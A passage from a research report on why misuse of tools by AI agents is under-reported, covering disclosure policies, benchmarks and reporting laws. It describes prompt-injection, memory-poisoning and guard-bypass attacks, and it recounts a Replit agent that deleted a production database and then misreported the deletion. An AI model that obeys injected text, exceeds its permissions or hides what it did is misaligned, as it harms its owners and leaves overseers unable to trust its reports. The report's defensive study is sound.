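Testing doesn't make up for this. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark that covers attacks that persist across sessions or lie dormant inside a model. Yet these attacks can work very well in the laboratory. In one experiment that Chu cites, researchers tried to plant false memories using only ordinary queries, and 98.2% of their attempts succeeded.

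Chu also categorized the papers by which part of the agent an attack targets and how long the attack takes. Of 144 assignments, only nine (6.3%) concerned slow attacks on groups of agents, their supply chains or the systems that oversee them. Chu did all the sorting alone. The search left out most vendor advisories and hacker conference talks, so published research may not reflect what practitioners have found. Chu lists a slow memory attack among three "production incidents" but gives no source for it. The evidence that memory poisoning is dangerous comes mainly from demonstrations, and it's unclear how often anyone has used it against real victims.

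Missing logs could also hide faster attacks. In the dishwasher case, the bank's records show a valid payment by the man's own agent. To discover the attack, an investigator would need to know which page the agent had read, what the hidden text said and why the agent then called the payment tool. Sotiropoulos advises companies to log everything an agent does and where its information came from.

An agent's own account of its actions cannot replace a log. In the case that Sotiropoulos classifies under rogue agents, a coding agent from the company Replit invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. A database's owner will eventually notice that it is gone, but the owner of a shopping agent may never notice one extra payment among many.

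It's hard to say how often logs are missing. Some OpenClaw users complained that they had no record of their agent's actions, but those complaints don't show that anyone attacked them. Documented cases of attacks hidden by missing logs are bound to be rare, because the logs would have been the evidence.

### Flaws that stay unpublished

Sometimes a finder has good evidence and there is still no public record, as happened at first with all three of the GitHub agents that leaked keys to Aonan Guan. Some features of tool misuse make this more likely.

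One is that the attack may not work reliably. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is "never quite identical twice". This affects all attacks on language models, but it affects attacks with several steps more. Suppose a model follows a hostile instruction 80% of the time. An attack that needs only one such step easily meets OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking attack work at least half the time. If the attack needs the agent to misuse five tools in a row, and each step succeeds independently 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about a third of the time:

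0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328

The longer attack could do far more damage, but OpenAI's rule would exclude it. The steps in a real attack aren't fully independent, since a model that has accepted one hostile instruction may be more likely to accept the next. Even so, a fixed success-rate threshold makes long chains less likely to qualify, and tool misuse often involves a chain. A finder who knows the rule may report only the first step, which is usually a prompt injection.

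Another problem arises when many products share one fault. The security company Adversa AI made one such fault, GuardFall, public around the start of July 2026. The company tested eleven popular open-source agents that can run commands on a developer's computer. According to SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks*, ten had a gap much like the one in OpenClaw's command policy. The shell could rewrite a command after the agent's guard had checked it, so a command that looked harmless could delete files or steal passwords.

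The attack works only if the model follows a hostile instruction, which is more likely if the instruction is buried in a project's files than if someone types it directly. The agent must also be running commands without asking for approval or without effective isolation from the rest of the computer. A developer who reads and approves every command would have a chance to stop the attack.

Adversa AI reasonably calls GuardFall a structural problem rather than a specific bug, but that doesn't settle who should publish what. Under the CVE Program's counting rules, ten agents with separate code should get ten identifiers. But each project could treat the weakness as a known limit of this kind of guard and wait for the others to act. SecurityWeek's article gives no identifier for any of the ten agents, although news articles often omit identifiers.

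If the ten records appear, they will probably describe command injection or a faulty check. A later study that sorts flaws by CWE label would count them as ordinary software defects, even though the attacker aims to make an agent misuse its most powerful tool.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse a tool without being attacked. In December 2025, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and it deleted everything on one of the computer's drives. The assistant had misinterpreted a routine request and had enough permission to delete the files.

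Adversa AI uses the Google assistant accident to illustrate tool misuse, while Sotiropoulos classifies Replit's deleted database under rogue agents. Both labels are defensible, since the Replit agent made up its own task and Google's assistant carried out a real one incorrectly. But the two accidents are alike in most ways, and a count of tool misuse would include only Google's.

Accidents like these belong in the AI Incident Database rather than in CVE records, which serve a different purpose. If tool misuse includes accidents, as it does in Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, CVE records can never cover all of it, and that gap is not a failure of the CVE Program.

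But an accident can also be evidence of a vulnerability. If an assistant can wipe a drive when asked to clear a cache, an attacker might be able to exploit the same permission by hiding a request in a file that the assistant reads. Somebody would still have to test this and report it to the vendor. The owner of the drive is more likely to focus on recovering the files, and a security researcher may never hear about the accident.

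### Evidence that agent flaws do get reported

TrendAI's count of CVE records on agents more than tripled in 2025, growing much faster than its count of all AI records. This shows that people find and publish agent flaws, but it is little evidence of what share goes unreported. If the number of agents in use more than quadrupled that year, the number of records per agent fell.

The advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand are stronger evidence. Excessive agency appeared in slightly more of them than prompt injection did, so agent risks are common in the record when an advisory can have several labels. This doesn't show whether tool misuse is under-reported, because a product can have excessive agency that nobody has yet abused.

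Researchers also steadily publish work on agents' tools and defences. GuardFall is one example, and several more appeared in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke agents in four different ways within about ten days. One team used poisoned memory, so even slow-acting attacks get some attention.

Another of the four, Manifold Security, studied Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click came from a person. Any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's mail. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had set Claude to act without asking.

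This attack needs no prompt injection, because the extension passes on a task that looks legitimate. Someone classifying the vulnerability would probably record it as a failure to check where a command came from, which is an old type of software defect. But the agent still uses its permitted access against its owner, as in many prompt injections. Anyone who looked for tool misuse only among prompt injections would miss this case.

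The same month, researchers showed that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over every other agent in its project (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*). They needed only one edit permission. Such work matters because Chu found that attacks that spread between agents, at least the slower ones, are among the least studied.

However, most of this work concerns well-known products. A security company gains more attention from breaking an Anthropic or Google product than from breaking an agent that one insurer uses to sort claims. There could therefore be a steady flow of disclosures about famous agents and almost none about the rest.

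### Which explanation fits which products?

For open-source agents, the evidence best supports the view that tool misuse and similar risks are reported, but labelled as other kinds of flaw. Anyone can inspect the code, and 39% of OpenClaw's advisories concern the parts that control what the agent does with its tools. Under CWE labels, many of these would count as faulty authorisation or command injection. Some flaws also go unfound for a while, even in popular projects. Adversa AI found the same weakness in ten of them in a single survey.

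There is direct evidence that finders and vendors leave confirmed flaws in vendor-hosted products unpublished. This isn't yet evidence that tool misuse is under-reported compared with other flaws, because a vendor can also fix an ordinary web flaw on its own servers without telling anyone. Showing a difference would require comparing the two kinds of report at the same vendor, and only the vendor has all the reports. There is some reason to expect a difference because vendors' rules exclude unreliable attacks and intended behaviour, and attacks on tools often involve both.

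Agents with long-term memory are plausibly the most likely to have flaws that nobody finds, because an attack can cause harm weeks later and benchmarks don't cover that delay. But no count of real victims supports this, and laboratory demonstrations can't show how many attacks have gone unnoticed outside the laboratory.

The theoretical case for under-reporting is strongest for agents that companies build for themselves, but these agents also have the least documentary evidence. Ordinary flaws in private software go unpublished too, but tool misuse may be reported less often than other flaws because more of it occurs in private agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all flaws in public products get a public record and that none in private products do. If 80% of tool misuse flaws and 40% of prompt injection flaws are in private agents, 10% of tool misuse flaws and 30% of prompt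 injection flaws get a record. Tool misuse flaws would then be recorded a third as often as prompt injection flaws, even if both were treated the same way. This conclusion depends on tool misuse being more concentrated in private agents than prompt injection is. Nobody has measured this, but it seems likely because private agents are where companies connect models to money and records.

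## Does disclosure practice shape what researchers study?

Academic research on AI agents seems to have the same gap as the public record. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) found that about two thirds of papers on agent security concern what an agent reads, and fewer than one in twenty concern what it does. Disclosure practice could be partly responsible if researchers pick their topics from CVE lists, bounty rules and OWASP's headings, but some research started years before any vendor asked for it.

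### Four papers on actions

Hossain and colleagues searched six databases for work published from 2023 to 2025, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers. They sorted the attacks in these papers by the layer of the agent where each attack arises:

| Layer | Examples of attacks | Papers | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (taking in input) | prompt injection, jailbreaks, altered images | 56 | 66% |
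| Brain (reasoning and planning) | changed goals, hidden triggers in the model | 35 | 41% |
| Interaction (other agents and shared memory) | forged messages between agents | 24 | 28% |
| Action (using tools and running code) | tool misuse, code injection, escape from a sandbox | 4 | 4.7% |

Some papers count towards more than one layer, so the shares add up to 140%.

The researchers call this distribution "misaligned with real-world risk", but they didn't measure that risk. They rated severity by the worst cases described in the literature.

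The 4.7% also depends on how they labelled the papers. They coded each paper by its primary attack mechanism, so a paper in which hidden text makes an agent send money to a thief would normally count as prompt injection. Advisories have the same labelling problem. Another of their tables counts every occurrence of each type of attack. Tool manipulation is the most common, with 54 occurrences, twice as many as direct and indirect prompt injection combined. The action layer has 82 of the 303 occurrences, or 27%. These counts are hard to interpret, since memory poisoning has 41 occurrences but only three papers. Still, they suggest that many papers discuss tool misuse without making it their main subject.

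One reviewer coded most of the papers. A second reviewer independently coded 15 of them, and the two agreed closely on the type of vulnerability (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). But a random sample of 15 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the four action papers, so the agreement is little evidence that the first reviewer found all the papers that belonged in the action layer.

Chu's survey instead puts indirect prompt injection in the tool-execution layer, because the hostile text reaches the agent through a tool's output. That layer received 27 of Chu's 144 assignments, or 19%, second only to attacks on the underlying model. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different papers and Chu's search ran four months longer. But putting one common attack in a different layer could explain much of the difference between 4.7% and 19%.

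Sorting by type of agent avoids some of this difficulty. Of the 85 papers in Hossain and colleagues' review, only 10 focus on tool-using agents and 3 on agents that run code, compared with 39 on groups of agents. Agents in a group may use tools too, but these figures suggest that the gap isn't only a result of labeling.

Attack papers also outnumber defence papers 47 to 12, or 3.9 to 1. The other 26 are surveys and frameworks. Hossain and colleagues count 17 defence studies elsewhere in the review, which would lower the ratio to 2.8 to 1. Chu's collection has 64 papers on attacks and 18 on defences, or 3.6 to 1, so this imbalance is better supported than the figure for actions.

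### Policies, incidents and conference papers

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' disclosure policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which involved 47 of the vendors, and with 260 AI security papers from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

The papers, like the policies, mostly concern technical attacks. More than half deal with adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), data poisoning or model extraction. Most of the incidents, however, involve content problems or malfunctions. Safety failures and other limitations of AI systems account for 25% of the incidents. Content problems account for 41% (26% involve discrimination or toxic content and 15% involve misinformation), but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them.

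The people who write bounty rules and the people who review papers for security conferences have similar training and may simply agree on what counts as security, so vendors' policies may not be what drew researchers towards technical attacks. A study of chatbots and discrimination would probably appear at a different kind of conference. The incident collection is skewed away from technical attacks because it relies on press reports and public submissions, which are more likely to include a chatbot's false statement about a politician than a leak that the vendor quietly fixed.

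The dates are also evidence against the idea that policies determine research. Researchers published the first academic model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said explicitly that it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Model extraction and a related technique, model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's answers, made up about a quarter of the conference papers from 2020 to 2024.

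Disclosure policies generally lagged behind the research. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 46% of the papers but 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies. Some vendors may have accepted reports of AI vulnerabilities earlier under their general rules, so the real delay for model extraction could be shorter than seven years.

Prompt injection may be an exception. Piao and colleagues found that the software company Asana mentioned prompt injection in its policy in 2020, only a year after academics showed that certain strings of text could manipulate a language model's output. They date the mention to March in one passage and June in another. Either date is surprisingly early, because the term "prompt injection" came into common use only in 2022. Asana may have meant something else by the term, or the date may be wrong.

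Vendors could still influence research they didn't start. Once Google pays for reports of model extraction, for example, more people may study it, or researchers may test Google's models instead of another company's.

### How disclosure could steer research

CVE lists can influence research by becoming datasets and then benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing systems. Ma and colleagues built a benchmark by turning 116 flaws from their collection of vulnerability records into repair tasks. They then tested how well AI coding tools could repair each flaw without breaking the software.

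Only seven of the 116 tasks involve an agent choosing a tool or filling in its arguments. One more successful repair raises a coding tool's score on that group by 14 percentage points, so small differences between coding tools mean little. The group of flaws in which a model writes harmful code has 20 tasks, each worth 5 points. A researcher who wants a reliable result has good reason to work on the larger group.

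Some agent flaws can't be included in such a benchmark. EchoLeak has a CVE record, but nobody outside Microsoft has the code that would need repair. Aonan Guan's Claude finding concerned a tool with public code, but it seems to have no record, so a search of vulnerability databases would miss it.

Reports fell after HackerOne's customers cut their rewards, which suggests that bounties influence where researchers direct their attention. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak is more than four times the top reward for hijacking an agent in OpenAI's safety programme. The jailbreak may be much harder to find, but a researcher who lives on bounties will notice the difference in pay. University researchers depend more on publications, which may be why they studied model extraction for years before vendors' policies mentioned it.

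Named categories influence research when they become search terms. Chu used nine security terms to search for papers, including "prompt injection", "jailbreak" and "poisoning", but not "tool misuse" or "excessive agency". Omitting those two probably had little effect, since the list also included "attack" and "security", which most papers on tool misuse would contain. Piao and colleagues searched for glossary terms, some of them from OWASP, and could also have missed passages that described the same harms in other words.

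Closed products limit what outsiders can study. Testing one without permission can bring legal trouble, and many vendors offer little protection. Piao and colleagues found that only 18% of policies that don't mention AI include a safe-harbour clause, which protects researchers who test in good faith, compared with 67% of policies that do mention AI.

Researchers often build imitations instead. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a study of safety in tool-using agents, ran its harmful tasks on simulated data and local servers, not on live accounts or real financial and clinical systems. There are also ethical reasons to do this, since an experiment on a real hospital's agent could hurt patients even if the vendor allowed it. But an imitation contains only the tools and permissions its builders thought to include. Hossain and colleagues rated the papers they reviewed on four aspects of quality, and real-world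 applicability scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5.

### Other explanations for the imbalance

Hossain and colleagues think researchers study input attacks because these need only access to a model, early work on language models concentrated on prompts, and benchmarks for prompt injection and jailbreaks came first. They don't attribute this focus to disclosure practice.

Tool misuse is harder to set up and demonstrate than prompt injection, which may discourage academics as well as bounty hunters from working on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools. It takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment, but human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures it found.

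Prompt injection may also deserve most of the attention because it underlies many other attacks. Chu argues that every attack in the survey's tool-execution layer works because agents trust a tool's output, even though an outsider may have written it. If Chu is right, a defence that solved this problem would prevent many kinds of tool misuse.

It wouldn't prevent all of them, because agents also make mistakes without an attacker. In ToolEmu's tests, even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. An agent that emails the wrong person because it misread a name needs a different fix from one that follows instructions on a hostile web page.

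Another possibility is that research on agents' actions was rare mainly because the agents were new. Hossain and colleagues' search ended in December 2025, when MCP was a year old, and 62 of their 85 papers date from that year. Chu's search, which ran until April 2026, found seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
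|---|---|
| Disclosure practice steers researchers | Papers on a topic increase after vendors start paying for it or it gets a named category, while similar topics don't change |
| Prompt injection is the common root | Reviewers label each paper's way in and effect separately, and find that most injection papers measure harmful actions |
| Test environments cost too much | Research on actions grows after a cheap shared environment appears, even if vendors' rules stay the same |
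| Research lags behind products | A repeat of the review in 2027, with the same coding rules, finds a much larger share of action papers |

More than one explanation could be true, and they are hard to separate because disclosure rules, test environments and products often change together. OWASP published its list of agent risks in December 2025, and OpenAI began accepting reports of hijacked agents in its safety programme in March 2026. If papers on tool misuse double in 2027, both changes will appear to have contributed, but companies will also have put many more agents into use. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare tool misuse with another agent risk that became just as common over the same period without getting a new bounty or category, which nobody seems to have done.

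### Have benchmarks moved towards actions?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that benchmarks "do not merely measure progress; they direct it". Of the 80 agent security and safety benchmarks they reviewed, 61% state no rules for the agent's behaviour. In these benchmarks, an agent has to work out for itself that it shouldn't forge a passport, for instance. This rewards developers for training models with better judgement.

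A developer can enforce a stated rule, such as "never cancel a flight that has already departed", with a few lines of ordinary code. Hong and colleagues examined three sets of checkable rules, one of them written by a language model, and judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules. They think researchers have neglected this kind of defence because benchmarks don't require it. That is plausible, but they reviewed what the benchmarks contain, which doesn't show how researchers responded to them.

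Benchmarks test agents' actions far more often than one would expect from Hossain and colleagues' figure of 4.7%. Li and colleagues examined 40 agent-safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, all but one of which give the agent tools. They rated the coverage of tool misuse as high and of indirect prompt injection as only moderate. Sixteen of the benchmarks score whether the agent took a particular prohibited action, and another 10 score the outcome of the whole task.

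But Li and colleagues define tool misuse narrowly, as harm caused when an agent carries out a reasonable plan badly. If hidden text causes the harmful action, they classify the case as prompt injection. They also warn that coverage counts often overstate how deeply a benchmark tests a risk.

This interest in actions began before 2025. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether hostile text makes an agent call the attacker's tool. It has 17 user tools, 62 attacker tools and 1,054 test cases, which appear to be every pairing of the two sets of tools (17 × 62 = 1,054). Its designers could produce these cases without consulting CVE records. AgentDojo, another 2024 benchmark, checks whether an injected instruction changed the state of a simulated bank, mailbox or travel service.

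Newer benchmarks look more closely at what happens after an agent accepts an attack. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separately scores whether the agent goes along with the attack, whether the audit record shows evidence of harm, and whether the test environment actually changes. An agent may agree to delete a file and then fail to do it, so a test that reads only its answer would overstate the damage. Without extra protective instructions, the five systems tested went along with the attack in between 9.0% and 44.2% of tasks.

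*ToolHazard* (2026) tests agents on tasks that average about 16 steps, with 512 tools in all, and then checks the final state of the simulated environment. The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the attacker packaged the hostile text, ranging from 1.2% to 59.1% against GPT-5. A benchmark that used only one form of packaging could make GPT-5 look either nearly safe or highly vulnerable.

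Safety tests that check only a model's text can miss forbidden actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes models that refuse a request in their written answer but carry out the forbidden action through a tool. It also cites a survey of 210 general safety benchmarks, most of which evaluate only text. Tests designed for agents therefore focus on actions much more than safety testing as a whole does.

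Even benchmarks that check real effects usually report only whether the attack succeeded, according to *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026). A deleted local file and a leak to another organisation would then count the same, although the leak could do far more harm. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) points out that researchers often ask a language model to write the test cases, and that it tends to produce obvious, expected failures, so unusual combinations of permitted actions may go untested.

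Most of these attacks still begin with prompt injection. All six forms of attack in ToolHazard are injections. Three of the six in SafeClawBench are too, while two others concern memory and one concerns ambiguous requests. *Trust No Tool* (2026) departs further from this pattern, with tests in which no single prompt or tool call is clearly malicious and the danger appears only when the agent's earlier steps combine with its final action.

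All these studies examine tool-using agents by design, so they can't show what share of agent-security research now concerns actions. They do show why a repeat of Hossain and colleagues' review could miss a change in that share. A reviewer who gave each paper one label, based on how the attack begins, would put ToolHazard in the perception layer even though its scores depend on what the agent did.

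Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 34 use a sandbox with limited realism and only one, WASP, is classed as live. In WASP, attacks on web agents partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often not capable enough to finish what the attacker wanted. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence". This protection would disappear as agents improved.

Disclosure practice played a limited role here, because InjecAgent and AgentDojo were testing harmful tool calls more than a year before OWASP published its list of agent risks and before OpenAI opened its safety bounty. The list and the bounty may encourage more such work, but they can't have started it.

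## What would make disclosure of agent flaws more complete?

Suppose a landlord uses Keyholder, a hypothetical AI agent that reads tenants' repair requests, books tradespeople and texts them door codes. A researcher discovers that hidden text in a repair request makes Keyholder text a tenant's code to a stranger. The researcher may not know whether to tell the small company that makes Keyholder, the developer of its language model, or both. The test may have broken someone's terms of service. And the company can fix the flaw without telling anyone. Reformers have proposed remedies for each problem, but most would send more reports to people who already have too many.

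### One report for several companies

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems let the finder stay anonymous, and only two asked whether the flaw was already public, information that the people who triage reports consider critical. Researchers whose findings affected several companies often had to fill in several forms. The team found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

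An earlier proposal for a common process, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), would extend the practices of coordinated disclosure from vulnerabilities to all AI flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who find flaws, and shared routing of reports. FLARE-AI, an open-source web form, implements the standard report and the routing.

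The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For Keyholder the answers are no, yes and no, so the form treats the finding as a vulnerability. It then asks for details such as these:

| Field | Required? | Entry for Keyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | yes | a pseudonym and an email address |
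| System | yes | Keyholder 3.2, web version, and the name of its language model |
| Type of flaw | yes | prompt injection, excessive agency |
| Description | yes | hidden text in a repair request makes the agent text a door code to a stranger |
| Impact | yes | loss of privacy, risk of burglary |
| Date and time | yes | 3 November 2026, 14:10 |
| Session identifier | no | the number of the test session, so that the maker can find its logs |
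| Steps to reproduce | no | how to set up a test flat and submit the request |
| Statistical evidence | no | the attack worked in 14 of 20 tries |
| People affected | no | tenants and landlords |
| Place | no | Ireland |
| Policy broken | no | the maker's promise that only booked tradespeople get codes |
| Evidence | no | screenshots from the researcher's own phone |
| Public disclosure | no | none yet, planned in 90 days |

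A FLARE-AI report would give readers much more information than EchoLeak's one-sentence record. It has a field for the success rate, which CVSS lacks. It also classifies the attacker's tactics separately from the harm, so a finder can record both.

The form has no dedicated field for an agent's tools or permissions, so the researcher would have to describe them in free text. Three more fields would help: the tools the agent called (door-code lookup and text messages), its permissions (every flat, any phone number) and the approval it needed (none). Someone counting tool misuse could then find the Keyholder report even if the researcher had labelled it only as prompt injection. Anyone who adopts the form could add these fields because its code is open source.

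The researcher can download the finished report or send it to selected developers, government agencies and databases. If the researcher tags a model, the software adds that model's developer to the suggested recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model.

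Longpre and colleagues presented the system at a machine-learning conference in 2026, with a public demonstration site and commitments from several organisations to receive reports. They had consulted 49 experts and watched researchers use early versions to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The main objection to sending reports widely is that more people would learn about a flaw before anyone had fixed it. FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally, which removes one target for thieves, but every recipient still has a copy. Sending reports widely also makes more work for recipients. Keyholder's excessive permissions are its maker's responsibility, so the model's developer might spend an hour reading a report it can do little about.

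### Who decides whether a flaw is a flaw?

A better reporting form won't help if the developer says the behaviour is intended. Cattell and colleagues suggest having an independent panel settle such disputes. Each developer would publish a statement of what its model is for and what it should not do, and a flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside those limits. The limits could grow to include common uses the developer had not foreseen.

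The panel would also have to distinguish flaws from ordinary mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of one message getting past a spam filter is of little use, while an easy method for getting past it is valuable. They allow that some errors are unacceptable even once. A leaked door code might well be one of them, so a landlord shouldn't have to wait for repeated incidents before reporting it.

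Organisers tried such a panel at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024. Participants received statements of a model's intended use and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and the panel ruled on disputes. The trial showed that the procedure can work at an event where everyone has agreed to it. But no vendor has to accept an outside panel's ruling on a commercial product, and a vendor that writes its own statement of intent can write it narrowly. For example, if Keyholder's maker had written that the agent sends codes to any number given in a repair request, the panel might have to rule against the researcher.

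### Legal protection for testing

Some flaws are never reported because the finder fears a lawsuit. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and with lawyers who advise them. Some researchers had abandoned projects or kept vulnerabilities to themselves. One of them refused a stranger's offer to buy a stockpile of unpublished flaws for what the researcher described as a life-changing amount.

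The interviewees named contracts as a legal risk far more often than anti-hacking laws, because testing often breaks a product's terms of service. The study is qualitative and covers computer science research in general, so it can't show how many AI flaws stay hidden for this reason. AI companies can also punish a breach by closing the researcher's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* described this risk for researchers who tested models in good faith without the company's approval.

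On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim, according to HackerOne (2026). The safe harbour covers tests of unintended outputs and ways around safety rules, which security policies often leave out. IBM (2025) defines the research it protects as testing or investigating a "security flaw or vulnerability", so a researcher who made a chatbot give dangerous medical advice might not qualify for IBM's protection.

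According to HackerOne's documentation, new programmes get the platform's older safe harbour for security research by default, but each company has to switch on the AI safe harbour. Adopting it doesn't change which products or flaws are in scope, so a company could promise not to sue someone for testing a jailbreak and still refuse the report.

Agents create a further problem, because the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Keyholder's maker could authorise tests of Keyholder, but not of the outside model or the text-message service it uses. If the model's developer banned a researcher over a test, Keyholder's maker could offer support but couldn't restore the account.

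The law protects AI research less clearly than security research. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers only prosecutions, so it doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could change it.

Another US law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have had an exemption since 2015. HackerOne and others asked for a broader one covering AI safety research, but the 2024 ruling did not grant it, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Copyright Office clarified that some methods of testing AI don't break the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns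 in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that bypassing encryption to study AI for reasons other than security probably still breaks it. The Office considers exemptions every three years, so the next round is due in 2027.

Companies may worry that a thief will claim to have been a researcher. HackerOne's definition of good faith excludes extortion and requires anyone who finds a flaw to avoid harm. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether someone met the standard. Sharing the decision is fairer to researchers, but a company whose customers' data has just leaked may be reluctant to do so.

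### Legal duties to report

A safe harbour makes it easier to tell a vendor about a flaw, but the vendor can still keep the report to itself. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has limited that freedom by requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The Act covers apps and computer programs as well as devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Manufacturers report through one website, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The site was live by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

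Once Keyholder's maker learns that a burglar has used the flaw, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Making landlords approve each text message would count as a mitigating measure and start the 14 days, but if the maker instead waits for a language model that reliably ignores hidden text, the final report might never come due.

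These reports go to governments. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they normally go first to ENISA and the security team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That team then informs its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, unless it has security reasons to wait. The public can still benefit, because the Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users and ENISA adds fixed vulnerabilities to a public European database. An exploited agent flaw could therefore get a public record even if the vendor never requested a CVE identifier.

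But the duty to report a vulnerability begins only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it. Neither Aonan Guan's demonstrations on GitHub nor EchoLeak would have met that condition. It also gives manufacturers a reason to keep few logs of their agents' actions, since a company with few logs will seldom have such evidence. ENISA also plans to accept voluntary reports from anyone, including reports of near misses, but that function was not part of the September launch.

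Other agents fall outside the Act. The Act treats a manufacturer's servers as part of a product when the product needs them for one of its functions, but it may not cover an agent that exists only as a website. It doesn't cover an agent that a company builds for its own staff, because the company isn't selling a product. Organisations that support open-source projects must report to the extent that they take part in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). A volunteer who maintains an agent as a hobby generally doesn't have to report.

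The rest of the Act generally applies from 11 December 2027, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone exploited them. For agents that count as products, these requirements will do more than the current duty to prevent silent repairs like those that followed Guan's reports.

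The EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents apply only once harm has occurred, so they don't cover a flaw that a researcher discovers before it causes harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report incidents that include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

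US state laws apply to even fewer events. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone and the theft of a model's weights that leads to a death. The state's public-records law doesn't give outsiders access to these reports. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for similar incidents and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

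The duties would probably apply to agent failures as follows:

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher shows that a coding agent leaks keys, with no known attack | no | no | no |
| A burglar gets a door code from Keyholder | yes, if Keyholder counts as a product | probably not | no |
| A coding agent wipes its owner's drive by mistake | perhaps, as a severe incident | probably not | no |
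| A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their religion | no | yes, once the duty applies | no |
| An attacker fools a company's in-house invoice agent | no | no | no |

It is unclear whether the wiped drive counts as a severe incident. A severe incident doesn't need an attacker, since manufacturers must say on ENISA's form whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act, which implies that they can answer no. But the incident must affect the product's ability to protect data or functions, and a manufacturer could argue that its agent merely misunderstood a request.

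Even a full set of reports might not show how common agent flaws are. ENISA must publish a trend report every two years, with the first due by September 2028. Its reporting form has fields for the product's category and the nature of the vulnerability but none for AI. Analysts would have to search the descriptions for agent flaws, as researchers already do with CVE records.

### The backlog

Every new reporting channel needs people to read the reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Much of the increase in reports comes from people using AI to look for flaws in all kinds of software, so reports on agents have to compete with the rest for reviewers' time.

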